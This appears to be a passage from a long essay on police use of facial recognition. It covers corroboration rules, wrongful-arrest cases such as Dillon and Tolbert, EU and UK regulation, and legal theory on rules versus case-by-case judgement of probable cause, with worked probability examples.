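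Most of New York's checks therefore concern whether two faces look alike. Detroit also requires two approvals of the case as a whole. Its lead report must also state how many other photographs of the candidate were in the database. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) points out that the search did not return these as leads. If the software returned one photograph of a man but not six others, a defence lawyer has a good argument that the match was a fluke. But the warrant request goes to the county prosecutor, and the rules do not expressly require anyone to show the report to the judge.

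Even Detroit's wording leaves open what counts as independent. Its examples of other ways to establish probable cause include phone data, DNA and "eyewitness testimony", and the form for recording further evidence has a box for witness statements. An investigator could tick that box for a witness who named a neighbour before seeing any photographs, which is good corroboration, but also for one who looked at the candidate's picture and agreed that he resembles the thief, which is not.

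None of the four policies specifies how much evidence is enough. In August 2023, James White, then Detroit's police chief, said other evidence must indicate that the suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime", according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. This test would exclude a man who was in another state at the time, but not the thousands of people who live near a shop and could have walked into it.

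### Why a line-up may only repeat the match

Robert Dillon's case shows what a looser rule permits. The Jacksonville Beach police had a written order that classed face search results as "strictly investigative leads". According to the ACLU of Florida, the order had no rules on what evidence a warrant application needed, how to build a line-up around a match, what to tell a magistrate or which supervisor had to review the case. The ACLU has since amended the complaint, and the allegations remain untested.

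In November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen, and the complaint alleges that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched with those photographs or images of no better quality. A sergeant there reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, was "a 93% match on facial features." When the investigating officer called him, Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose.

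More than two months after the incident, the police showed the restaurant's manager a line-up of six photographs that included Dillon's. She picked him and wrote that she was 100 percent sure. The police never showed any photographs to the girl. In the warrant application, the officer noted that the manager had chosen the same man as the software, as though these were two independent identifications.

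The complaint argues that the manager's choice repeated the match rather than confirming it, because the search and the line-up both tested resemblance to the offender. It adds that the police chose fillers who looked like Dillon, and that the manager saw the photographs one at a time and then all together, which let her compare them with each other instead of with her memory.

The manager's identification has some value. She told police that the offender was a regular customer, and a witness who has seen a man several times should be better at rejecting a lookalike than one who saw him once. But a regular customer was very unlikely to live in Fort Myers. The officer used her identification in the application but left out her remark that the offender was a regular.

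Nobody knows how often a lookalike misleads a witness in this way. In *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023) listed as an open concern whether face searches increase the similarity between suspect and culprit enough to contribute to misidentifications. According to the complaint, witnesses mistakenly picked the suspect from a line-up in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests. The error rate can't be calculated from that figure, because a witness who correctly rejects a lookalike usually prevents the arrest, and the case never becomes known.

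The defendants disagree about who should have caught the error. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database, replied that facial recognition results "are never 'matches'" and that only the officer who decided there was probable cause is liable, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU also told CBS News that the technology "does not and cannot produce matches". The arresting officer did have the last chance to investigate, but the complaint alleges that the sergeant who ran the search did not tell him how many candidates it had returned, what the others scored or that poor images make a result less reliable. It also alleges that the officer knew the images were poor and that there is no sign he asked about any of this.

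### How much the line-up adds

Bayes' rule quantifies the difference between a witness who confirms a match and one who repeats it. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if he is innocent.

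Suppose that after a face search there is a 0.2 probability that the candidate is the offender. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In an ordinary line-up, where the police suspect the man for reasons unrelated to his face, a witness might pick him 60% of the time if he is guilty and 6% of the time if he is innocent. The likelihood ratio is 60/6, or 10:

0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5/3.5 = 0.71

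Now suppose that the suspect is in the line-up because of the search. If he is innocent he is a lookalike, and the witness might pick him 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 60/40, or 1.5:

0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375/1.375 = 0.27

The percentages are invented, but any similar set would give the same pattern. The witness does and says the same thing in both cases. An officer who treats the second line-up like the first will believe that a probably innocent suspect is probably guilty.

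More evidence of the same kind helps very little. A second contaminated line-up, like the one in Jalil Richardson's case, would raise the probability that the suspect is the offender from 0.27 to 0.36 at most, and by less if both witnesses are reacting to the same resemblance. One piece of independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise it from 0.27 to 0.79. Two such pieces without any line-up would raise it from 0.2 to 0.96, above the cut-off of 0.9 that follows from treating a wrongful arrest as nine times as bad as a missed one. A rule that requires two further items of evidence could therefore allow an arrest at a probability of 0.36 or 0.96, depending on the items.

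Evidence of innocence changes the probability in the same way. The police in Dillon's case checked automatic licence plate readers for his two vehicles and found no trace of either in the county on the day of the crime or the days before and after. If the readers would miss a guilty driver half the time, that result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 and lowers the probability from 0.27 to 0.16, which is below its level before the line-up. The officer did not mention the result in the warrant application. Detroit's form for further investigation would not have prompted him to, because it lists kinds of evidence that support probable cause and has no box for evidence that the suspect is innocent.

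### Taking the match away

One proposed remedy is to ask what evidence would remain if the AI output were removed. American courts already do something similar under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Franks v. Delaware*. If a defendant proves that an officer knowingly or recklessly put a false statement in a warrant application, the court removes the statement and asks whether the rest still establishes probable cause. Courts can also treat misleading omissions this way, asking whether the missing fact would have defeated probable cause.

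The result depends on how much the judge removes. If a judge struck only the words "93% match" from the application against Dillon, a confident identification by the manager would remain, and many judges would accept it. If the judge also struck everything that existed only because of the match, including the line-up, that would leave a description of a white man in a black jacket who often ate at a restaurant 300 miles from Dillon's home, and no reason to suspect Dillon.

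The second version gives the right answer for Dillon but would be unworkable as a general rule. Suppose phone records had placed him at the restaurant that night. Police would have requested them only because the software had named him, so this version would remove them too. It would remove all evidence gathered about a candidate after a search, so no match could lead to an arrest, however strong that evidence was.

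A better test is how likely the evidence would be to point to this candidate if he were an innocent lookalike. Resembling the offender makes a man more likely to be picked by witnesses and recognized by officers in the footage, but it does not make his phone location, fingerprints or card payments more likely to place him at the restaurant. A written rule could therefore require at least one item from a list of evidence that does not depend on appearance, and the list would exclude every identification from a photograph. In Dillon's case, such evidence may have been easy to get. According to the complaint, the offender had probably ordered through the restaurant's app or website, and the police never asked for the order or payment records.

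Some crimes leave no evidence except an image of a face and a witness's identification. Under this test, a guilty person could escape arrest in such a case even if the witness remembered him correctly. A police force that adopts the test accepts those failures in exchange for fewer wrongful arrests.

### Court rulings on matches and warrants

The recent rulings have not settled whether a match alone can support a warrant. The closest case is from Cleveland, where in February 2024 cameras recorded a fatal shooting and the gunman running towards an apartment building. Six days later, detectives watching live cameras saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave the area of the building and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a fusion centre. A search with Clearview AI's software returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to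 the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025).

The detective applied for a warrant to search Tolbert's home. He wrote that police had "received an identification" from the fusion centre but did not mention facial recognition or the other photographs. Officers found a handgun, and prosecutors charged Tolbert with murder. The trial judge excluded the evidence, comparing the fusion centre to an anonymous informant whose source admitted to being unreliable.

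*State v. Tolbert* (Court of Appeals of Ohio, 2025) reversed that decision, though not because the judges considered the match sufficient. The trial judge had made no finding on whether the detective had knowingly or recklessly misled the court, or on whether the rest of his application was enough for a warrant. He had also not considered whether turning a lead into an "identification" was an inference the judge who issued the warrant should have had the chance to test. The appeal court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide these points.

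The removal test is harder to apply here than in Dillon's case. Before police had a name, they had used a man's movements to link him to the building, and a search warrant concerns a place as much as a person. But Tolbert's lawyers argued that the cameras showed the suspect entering and leaving a different building on the night of the murder. The face search also compared Tolbert only with the man in the shop, so even a perfect result would not have settled the most important question, which was whether that man was the gunman.

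The dispute has since returned to the appeal court. The NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief filed in April by a national association of defence lawyers, defends the exclusion of the evidence and argues that the detective presented his own inference as fact. He may have kept silent about the source of the name simply because the fusion centre's report carried a disclaimer that its results were not permitted in "any court filing". An officer who obeys that disclaimer can't tell a judge how he got the name, whereas Detroit's officers must attach the report to their request.

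In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors must give defendants information about facial recognition tools used in an investigation (Knapp, 2026, *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use*). According to the ACLU of Florida, Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch in 2015 over a $50 drug sale after a search with a low confidence score, and he did not get enough information to challenge the system. Disclosure after charges comes too late to prevent an arrest, and it may not prevent a conviction. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told reporters that people arrested on a scan and a line-up often face strong pressure to plead guilty.

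A man named Killinger is suing in Nevada over an arrest that followed a false match. The complaint, as reported in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, cites the arresting officer's January 2026 testimony that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none. If the complaint reports him accurately, the officer knew the rule by the time he testified, but nobody had required him to show corroboration before making the arrest.

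Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would have little effect on warrants. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness. The court could admit the evidence only if it met the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods that were applied reliably. The federal judiciary's advisory committee published the proposal in August 2025, and public comment closed on 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force, and on the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

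The Federal Rules of Evidence do not govern applications for warrants, and most of these prosecutions take place in state courts, which have their own rules. Prosecutors can also avoid the question of whether the technology is reliable by leaving the match out at trial. They did so in Tolbert's case, so the judge held no hearing on it.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, includes a version of the sole-basis rule. For retrospective facial recognition, Article 26(10) forbids police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. An arrest is such a decision, but the article, like American policies, does not define what else the police must have.

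The same article requires police to get authorisation from a court or another binding authority within 48 hours when they use such a system to look for a particular suspect or convicted person. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, an exception that would probably have covered the search that produced Dillon's name. Police must also record every use in the case file, so a defence lawyer can ask for the record.

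Article 14(5) bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities where the requirement is considered disproportionate, so a national parliament can exempt its own police. A second reviewer helps guard against carelessness, but two people who look at the same pair of photographs may both accept a close lookalike, and their agreement about the match does not corroborate the crime.

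Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with other duties for the same class of high-risk system. The Act as originally passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already on the market comply. Article 5(3) separately bans adverse decisions based solely on the output of live facial recognition, and has applied since February 2025.

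## The case for binding written criteria

Most corroboration rules let the officer decide what other evidence is enough. Supporters of binding written criteria want to settle that before the officer knows who the suspect is. They argue that two people with the same evidence against them should get the same decision, and that people should be able to work out in advance when the police may stop them. Outsiders can also check and contest a decision more easily if the test was written down before the officer made it.

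Supporters also worry that once an AI system has produced a name, investigators may discount evidence that points away from that person. Robert Dillon's complaint alleges that the officer left a licence plate check that favoured Dillon out of the warrant application. If the police force had required the officer to write down before the search what would count against a candidate, he would have found it harder to treat that check as irrelevant afterwards.

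### Why follow a rule that misfires

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defended rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). He described a rule as a generalisation that serves a purpose but doesn't fit it exactly. Detroit's ban on arrests based only on a match and a line-up, for example, keeps innocent lookalikes out of jail, but it also protects a guilty man whom the witness has known for years and identifies correctly.

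If an officer may ignore a rule whenever it seems not to serve its purpose, he is only following the purpose, and the rule adds nothing. To make a difference, the rule has to bind him in some cases where it gives the wrong result. Schauer accepts those wrong results because officials often can't tell which cases they are. If officers may depart from the rule when it gives the wrong result, they will also depart from it when they wrongly believe it does.

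Suppose there are 100 suspects against whom the police have only a match and a line-up, and 30 of them are guilty. A strict rule prevents every arrest and so misses all 30. If officers may make exceptions, they might arrest 20 people, of whom 15 are guilty and five innocent. If a missed arrest counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful arrest as nine, the strict rule causes 30 units of harm, while allowing exceptions causes 15 + (5 × 9), or 60. Exceptions are worth allowing only if more than 90% of the people arrested under them are guilty. If the two errors were equally bad, the officers would need to be right just over half the time. The case for a strict rule therefore depends on how well officers choose their exceptions and how much worse a wrongful arrest is than a missed one.

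Schauer was less impressed by the argument that rules treat like cases alike. A rule also treats unlike cases alike, because it ignores differences that may matter. Detroit's rule does not distinguish between a witness who saw a stranger for ten seconds and one who recognised a neighbour. A more modest fairness argument survives this criticism, which is that a fixed test gives an officer less room to weigh things that should not count, such as a suspect's neighbourhood or the pressure to close a case.

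### When it pays to decide in advance

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow treated the choice between the two as a question of when to work out what the law requires. A rule usually takes more work to prepare, while a standard takes more work to use because everyone who applies it, or tries to predict how it will be applied, has to repeat some of the work.

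How often the same question arises therefore matters a great deal. If a rule costs F more to prepare than a standard and saves s each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases, n, is large enough:

n > F / s

Suppose a proper study of image quality and thresholds costs £1 million more than a general instruction to be careful, and saves £5 of a reviewer's time per search. The study would pay for itself after 200,000 searches, or about eight months' use of Britain's national database. These costs are invented, but at this volume even a small saving per search soon covers a large preparation cost.

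Few investigations will repeat the facts of Qeyeon Tolbert's case, which combined a face search, a man's walk and a dispute over which building he entered. Nobody could sensibly write a rule for it beforehand. Kaplow's argument therefore supports fixed criteria more strongly for the repeated steps, such as which images are good enough to search and who must compare the faces, than for the final weighing of evidence. He also pointed out that a rule need not be simple. A police force could set different thresholds for sharp and blurred images, as long as it chose them in advance.

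### Noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein add a different argument in *Noise* (2021), their term for unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. When they had underwriters at an insurance company price identical risks, the typical difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average price, about five times what the company's executives expected. Such errors do not cancel out when one customer pays too much and another too little, or when an innocent man is jailed and a guilty one released.

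Their analysis separates average error, or bias, from scatter:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.3 that a candidate is the offender, and three officers estimate it at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Their average is correct, so they have no bias, but their noise gives a mean squared error of about 0.027. A formula that always gave 0.4 would be off by 0.1 every time, for a mean squared error of only 0.01. A formula that always gave 0.5 would have a mean squared error of 0.04, which is worse than the officers'. In this example, a consistent rule is more accurate than the officers if it is off by less than about 0.16.

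This is a good reason to accept a slightly inaccurate rule, but it doesn't apply directly to arrests. If the cut-off is 0.9, none of the three officers would make an arrest, so their disagreement does no harm. Noise matters most when estimates fall on both sides of the cut-off. The argument also assumes that reviewers apply a written criterion in the same way, which is less likely if the criterion contains words like "reliable" or "independent".

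### What the court required in *Bridges*

In Britain, the legal argument for written criteria rests on whether people can foresee how the police will use their powers. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the police to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". A published police policy can be part of that law, but it must be clear enough to prevent officers from acting arbitrarily. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, and in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) the Court of Appeal held that the force's policies failed this test.

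The Court of Appeal objected to the discretion the force's policies gave officers over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain the reasoning in a later High Court judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The Court of Appeal accepted categories such as people suspected of an offence or wanted on a warrant, because they were objective. But the force could also list "other persons where intelligence is required", which the court found too uncertain and subjective. The force had no criteria for choosing locations.

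Bridges won this point even though the court considered the effect on him negligible. The court first asks whether a power has proper limits, and then, as a separate question, whether a particular use of it is disproportionate.

Two earlier rulings on stop and search show what the test requires. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a broad British counter-terrorism power that let officers stop people on a hunch. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld another broad power, to search for weapons without individual suspicion, but this one had conditions that a court could check. A senior officer had to have a reasonable belief, supported by evidence, that the power was needed, and had to limit its use to a defined area and period. The grounds also had to be recorded in writing.

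*Bridges* is weaker support for strict rules than it may appear. Bridges's lawyers argued that police should need reason to suspect that the people they want will be at the location, and that watchlists should be limited to serious criminals. As Holgate and Farbey note, neither of the courts that heard the case considered these safeguards necessary. The lower court also said that the legal framework did not need to fix the "sensitivity settings", which would include a match threshold. The Court of Appeal overturned the lower court's conclusion that the use was lawful because of gaps in the rules on who could be put on a watchlist and where the technology could be used, not because of thresholds. Human rights law therefore requires written limits on discretion, but those limits can be loose and can include standards as well as rules.

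### Thompson and Carlo's challenge

In February 2024 a live facial recognition camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on the Metropolitan Police's watchlist and on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. The officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Thompson told Computer Weekly that his bank cards and passport had not been enough to convince them (*UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*).

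Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who runs Big Brother Watch, sued that May. The police reviewed their policy, conceded that parts of it were unclear, and later agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over* reports that the new policy, published in September 2024, dropped watchlist categories for "victims", "associates" and people at "risk of harm". Thompson and Carlo then challenged the new policy, arguing that it still gave officers too much discretion over where to put the cameras.

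They lost on 21 April 2026. The High Court found that the policy limited officers' discretion enough to satisfy the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. Under the policy, police may use live facial recognition only in hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect infrastructure or threatened public events, or where specific intelligence suggests a listed person is likely to be. Each use has its own rules on who may be on the watchlist, and an authorising officer must find the deployment proportionate. Clarke reports in *Pair lose High Court challenge against Met use of Live Facial Recognition* that the judges held that Londoners could foresee the consequences of travelling through these areas "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances".

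The ruling does not establish that these are good criteria. The claimants did not argue that the police use of the technology was disproportionate, and the judges said that discrimination had been only "faintly asserted". Page (2026) says in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Thompson has said he will appeal.

Criteria on who and where would probably not have prevented Thompson's stop either. A man suspected of a serious assault could be on a watchlist under the new policy, and a camera could still mistake his brother for him. Thompson needed a rule for ending a stop, such as one that ends it once a person produces a passport in another name and officers have no reason to think it false. The policy has specially trained officers decide whether a match is "viable" and what to do next, so the decision that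 mattered most to him still depends heavily on their judgement.

### A precise rule can be precisely wrong

Critics of fixed criteria object that a precise test can measure the wrong thing. The Metropolitan Police's definition of a crime hotspot is an example. According to Holgate and Farbey, the force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores them on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened. A hexagon can qualify if its crime rate is in the top quarter for the local police command area.

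Every command area has a top quarter, however safe the area is. A hexagon can also qualify if crime is rising there faster than in three quarters of the others. If the two groups did not overlap, half of the hexagons would qualify. Officers may also rely on "operational experience" of future crime instead of data. Thompson and Carlo used an expert analysis by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, to argue that police could choose almost any busy part of London. The court answered that a broad power is not necessarily arbitrary.

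Supporters of written criteria reply that people can find an error in a written criterion and correct it for everyone. Utley could analyse the hotspot definition because the force had written it down, but he could not have mapped the hunches of individual inspectors. The National Physical Laboratory could show how a threshold of 0.80 affected Black women because the software applies a threshold the same way in every search. The settlement compensated only Thompson, but removing "associates" as a watchlist category also protects other people who might have been put on the list.

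This reply is right about what written criteria make possible, but someone still has to look for the error and have the power to fix it. British police chiefs reversed their correction to the biased retrospective search threshold within weeks, and outsiders can't check a setting the Home Office won't publish. The replacement algorithm won't be available to police until 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. A bad written criterion can also do more damage than a bad individual decision while it lasts, because every officer who follows it repeats the mistake.

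### What advocates want written into law

These weaknesses help explain why campaigners ask for disclosure and outside approval as well as stricter tests. The International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO) has published 18 principles for police use of facial recognition. It wants a specific law that lets people foresee the exact conditions of use, and a judge's approval before each use. In an emergency, a senior officer outside the investigation could approve the use, but police would still have to ask a judge within 48 hours. Anyone police question or arrest after a search would receive the full list of candidates, their scores, and the threshold, including any change police made to it.

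INCLO would also forbid police to act on a match supported only by a witness's identification. Detroit has a similar rule, but INCLO goes further and says that a face search should never lead to a person being put in a line-up. Under that rule, police would not have shown Dillon's photograph to the restaurant manager. Read literally, the rule would also stop police from using a line-up after phone records had independently placed a suspect at the scene, so it will sometimes misfire in Schauer's sense. INCLO opposes live facial recognition altogether.

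In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, opened in December 2025, Britain's Home Office acknowledged that the existing rules are hard to find. To understand the legal basis for cameras on their high street, a resident of Croydon in south London would typically have to read four pieces of legislation and a national guidance document, as well as the local force's policy, legal documents and impact assessments. A person who has to read all of this to learn the rules can hardly foresee when police may scan her.

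Respondents disagreed about how much detail a statute should specify. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, argue that a closed list of technologies or circumstances would need revision almost immediately. They prefer standards such as necessity, proportionality and scientific validity, with stricter requirements for riskier activities. To make these standards binding, they would require an independent regulator to approve high-risk uses in advance and make it an offence to act outside the rules. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposes putting general rules and key safeguards in an Act and the details in secondary legislation. William Webster, the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked for clear definitions of "serious harm" and "intrusiveness",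 according to Biometric Update's *Set and enforce clear lines for police biometrics, UK Commissioner tells policymakers*.

Twelve campaign groups, including Big Brother Watch and Liberty, made more specific demands in a joint statement that Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reported in June 2026. They would allow live facial recognition only when there is a threat to life, or to find people reasonably suspected of serious crimes, missing people, or victims of kidnapping or trafficking. Police would have to justify their belief that the person they want will be at the location and show that they have tried other ways to find that person. A judge or independent authority would approve each deployment. Some of these demands are close to safeguards the courts declined to require in *Bridges*, so the groups need Parliament to impose them.

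The government published its plans on 4 November 2026. Deployments would have to be proportionate and based on intelligence, and officers would need grounds to believe that wanted people may be in the area, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). This is stricter than *Bridges* required but less strict than the campaigners want, since officers in a large city will nearly always have grounds to think that a wanted person may be nearby. Police would also need independent tests for bias, and a new watchdog could take enforcement action against forces that broke the rules, which might lead to a court injunction.

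Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* quotes the government as saying the law will require "justification according to specific criteria and consideration of detailed guidance". The factors will include the seriousness of the crime, the scale of the deployment and its effect on people's rights. The Home Office is also considering live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement, which could include civil breaches. Specific criteria can therefore widen police powers as well as limit them, depending on what the government writes.

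Some of the detail will go into codes of practice, which Big Brother Watch says offer "little legal accountability if breached". Breaching the existing Surveillance Camera Code, for example, does not by itself make anyone liable, although a court can take the breach into account. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that in mid-November, when the Police Reform Bill was not yet before Parliament, Webster asked which safeguards the government would put in the Act and which it would leave to a code. He also asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality.

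## The case for judging each case on all its circumstances

Shaun Thompson showed police near London Bridge his passport, which was better evidence of who he was than the camera's match to his brother. No match threshold could take the passport into account, because the software compares only faces. The officers gave it too little weight, but a rule requiring them to arrest everyone above a certain score would have made them ignore it. Supporters of case-by-case judgement think such situations are common. They argue that any list of criteria made in advance leaves out facts that turn out to matter, so someone has to be free to act on those facts.

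### What the authors of a rule can't foresee

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of this problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this feature of rules their open texture. He traced it to two limits on the people who write them: they can't know every combination of facts that will arise, and they haven't decided what they want in the combinations they didn't imagine. If the rule's writers didn't think about toy cars, whoever applies the rule to one has to decide whether a quiet park matters more than a child's fun.

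Detroit's requirement of "independent" evidence is similarly unclear in some cases. An officer who has arrested a man before and recognises him in the footage may be a good independent witness, or may only have noticed the same resemblance that produced the software's match.

A criterion can also be clear and give an absurd result. Suppose a police force's rule forbids facial recognition searches with any face under 64 pixels between the eyes, and the only picture of a man who has abducted a child has 60. The search might return many lookalikes, but ruling them out would take a few hours of police work, and the child may be in danger. Whoever wrote the rule would not want officers to follow it here. Schauer would reply that officers who are free to make this exception will also make worse ones.

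Hart thought that rules clearly settle most cases, and that every legal system compromises between setting rules people can apply without fresh judgement and leaving some questions open until a case arises. His argument shows that the police will have some discretion whatever they write down, but not how much they should have.

### The Supreme Court's rejection of checklists

American law leaves much discretion over probable cause. In May 1978 police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter claiming that Lance and Susan Gates sold drugs. The letter said that Susan would drive to Florida and leave the car there to be loaded with drugs, and that Lance would fly down and drive it back. A detective confirmed that Lance flew to West Palm Beach, went to a motel room registered to his wife and headed north by car the next morning. A judge issued a warrant, and police found about 350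 pounds of marijuana in the car.

The Illinois courts excluded the drugs under a two-part test from earlier Supreme Court decisions. Police who relied on a tip had to show how the informant knew and, separately, why anyone should believe the informant. The letter was anonymous, so it failed the test. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) the Supreme Court abandoned the test. It held that strength on one part could make up for weakness on the other, and that a judge should ask whether all the circumstances together gave "a fair probability" of finding evidence.

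The majority opinion, which Justia publishes, gave practical reasons. Tips vary too much for one rule to suit them all. Officers write warrant applications in a hurry, and some of the people who issue warrants aren't lawyers. Anonymous tips help to solve crimes, but few would pass a strict test. The facts of the case make this argument persuasive. The letter wrongly predicted that Susan Gates would fly home, when she drove back with her husband, and everything the police saw was legal. But her husband flew to Florida and started the drive of about 22 hours home the next morning, much as the letter had predicted, and that is hard to explain innocently.

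Even under its flexible approach, the Court doesn't let an officer get a warrant merely by swearing that he has reliable information from a credible person, because the judge would then be approving someone else's conclusion. The judge needs to know how the police got a suspect's name. The Cleveland detective's statement that police had "received an identification" of Qeyeon Tolbert comes close to such a bare assurance, although the rest of his application said more.

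*Florida v. Harris* (2013) extended the approach to a detection tool. Officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck over an expired licence plate, and his dog, Aldo, alerted at the driver's door. Wheetley found none of the drugs that Aldo could detect, but he did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. When he stopped Harris again, Aldo alerted again, and Wheetley found nothing of interest. The Florida Supreme Court ruled that training and certification were not enough to establish a dog's reliability. The state had to produce a set list of records in every case, including records of how often the dog had alerted in the field when there were no drugs, which Wheetley had not kept.

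The US Supreme Court reversed this unanimously. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Elena Kagan objected that one missing record would defeat a case however strong the other evidence was, and that a dog new to the job could never pass. She also considered field records poor evidence. If a dog misses hidden drugs, nobody searches the car or learns of the mistake. If it alerts and the police find nothing, the drugs may be well hidden or recently removed. In training, the trainers plant the drugs themselves, so they know when the dog is right.

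*Harris* is closer to a rule than its language suggests. If a genuine organisation has certified the dog after controlled tests, a court can presume that the dog's alert provides probable cause. The defendant can still challenge the tests or argue that the handler prompted the dog. In *Plausible Cause*, Brennan-Marquez (2017) acknowledges that many scholars read the case as near-blanket permission to search after an alert, but argues that it still requires judges to examine the particular alert.

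Both decisions concern what courts may demand under the Constitution. Neither prevents a police force or a legislature from adopting its own checklist, as Detroit has done.

### Is a face match like a dog's alert?

A dog and a face-matching algorithm both give police an answer without reasons. Testers can measure how often each is wrong, and a careless operator can make either less accurate. *Harris* might therefore seem to imply that a match from properly tested software should also create a presumption of probable cause.

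One problem is that police use the two tools differently. Wheetley used Aldo on a single truck, whose driver was shaking and breathing fast. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dog alerts at 90% of cars that contain drugs and 1% of cars that don't. If an officer uses it only on suspicious drivers, and one in five of them has drugs, 1,000 sniffs will produce 180 correct alerts and eight false ones, so about 96% of alerts are right. If the officer walks the same dog past 10,000 parked cars, ten of which contain drugs, it will give nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only 8% are right. A search of a national database is much more like the walk past the parked cars.

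A face match also provides less information about the crime. Brennan-Marquez observes that an alert usually leaves two explanations, wrongdoing or an error by the tool. But a face match can be correct even when the suspect is innocent, as may be true of Tolbert. Goldberg makes a related criticism of *Harris* in *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry*. She argues that a dog that smells drugs someone removed yesterday has performed correctly, but that an alert showing that a car used to contain cocaine is not enough to justify a search. The Court answered that a lingering smell still makes it fairly likely that police will find drugs or other evidence.

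Kagan's preference for controlled tests is also harder to apply to software. A trainer can test a dog by hiding drugs in ordinary cars, but the National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec's algorithm with good photographs and a database about a hundredth the size of the national one. Field records might be more useful for face searches than for dogs, because timesheets like Jalil Richardson's can show that a candidate was the wrong man.

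And Harris at least knew that a dog had sniffed his truck, but a suspect can't challenge a face search that nobody tells him about. The comparison with dogs therefore supports treating a match as one fact among others and letting the defence contest it, but only weakly supports presuming that a match is enough.

### What the judge is not told

The Supreme Court also stood by its refusal in *Pringle* to put a number on probable cause, in a passage of *Harris* that Indiana Courts (2013) quotes. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause* (2011) that this vagueness makes decisions more accurate. A warrant application lists the investigative steps that produced evidence against the suspect, but it generally leaves out steps that produced nothing and always leaves out steps that nobody took.

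Kerr imagines that police want to search a particular Harvard dormitory room for marijuana. Their only evidence is a reliable study that found marijuana in 60% of the rooms. Most people feel uneasy about granting the warrant, and Kerr thinks they are right to, because the police must have chosen this room for some reason and haven't given it. Suppose an undercover investigation had implicated half the rooms, 90% of which did contain marijuana, but not this one. If x is the chance for a room outside that group, then

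(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × x) = 0.6

so x is 0.3, half of what the study suggested. If the investigation had implicated 60% of the rooms, x would be only 0.15. (Kerr gives 10%, through a slip in the arithmetic.) The police may also have had a cheap, accurate marijuana detector and decided not to use it, perhaps because they expected it to find nothing.

If the Court set probable cause at 47%, Kerr expects a judge would compare 60% with 47% and sign the warrant. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to start from a given number and adjust too little. A judge who only has to find a "fair probability" can act on a feeling that something is missing.

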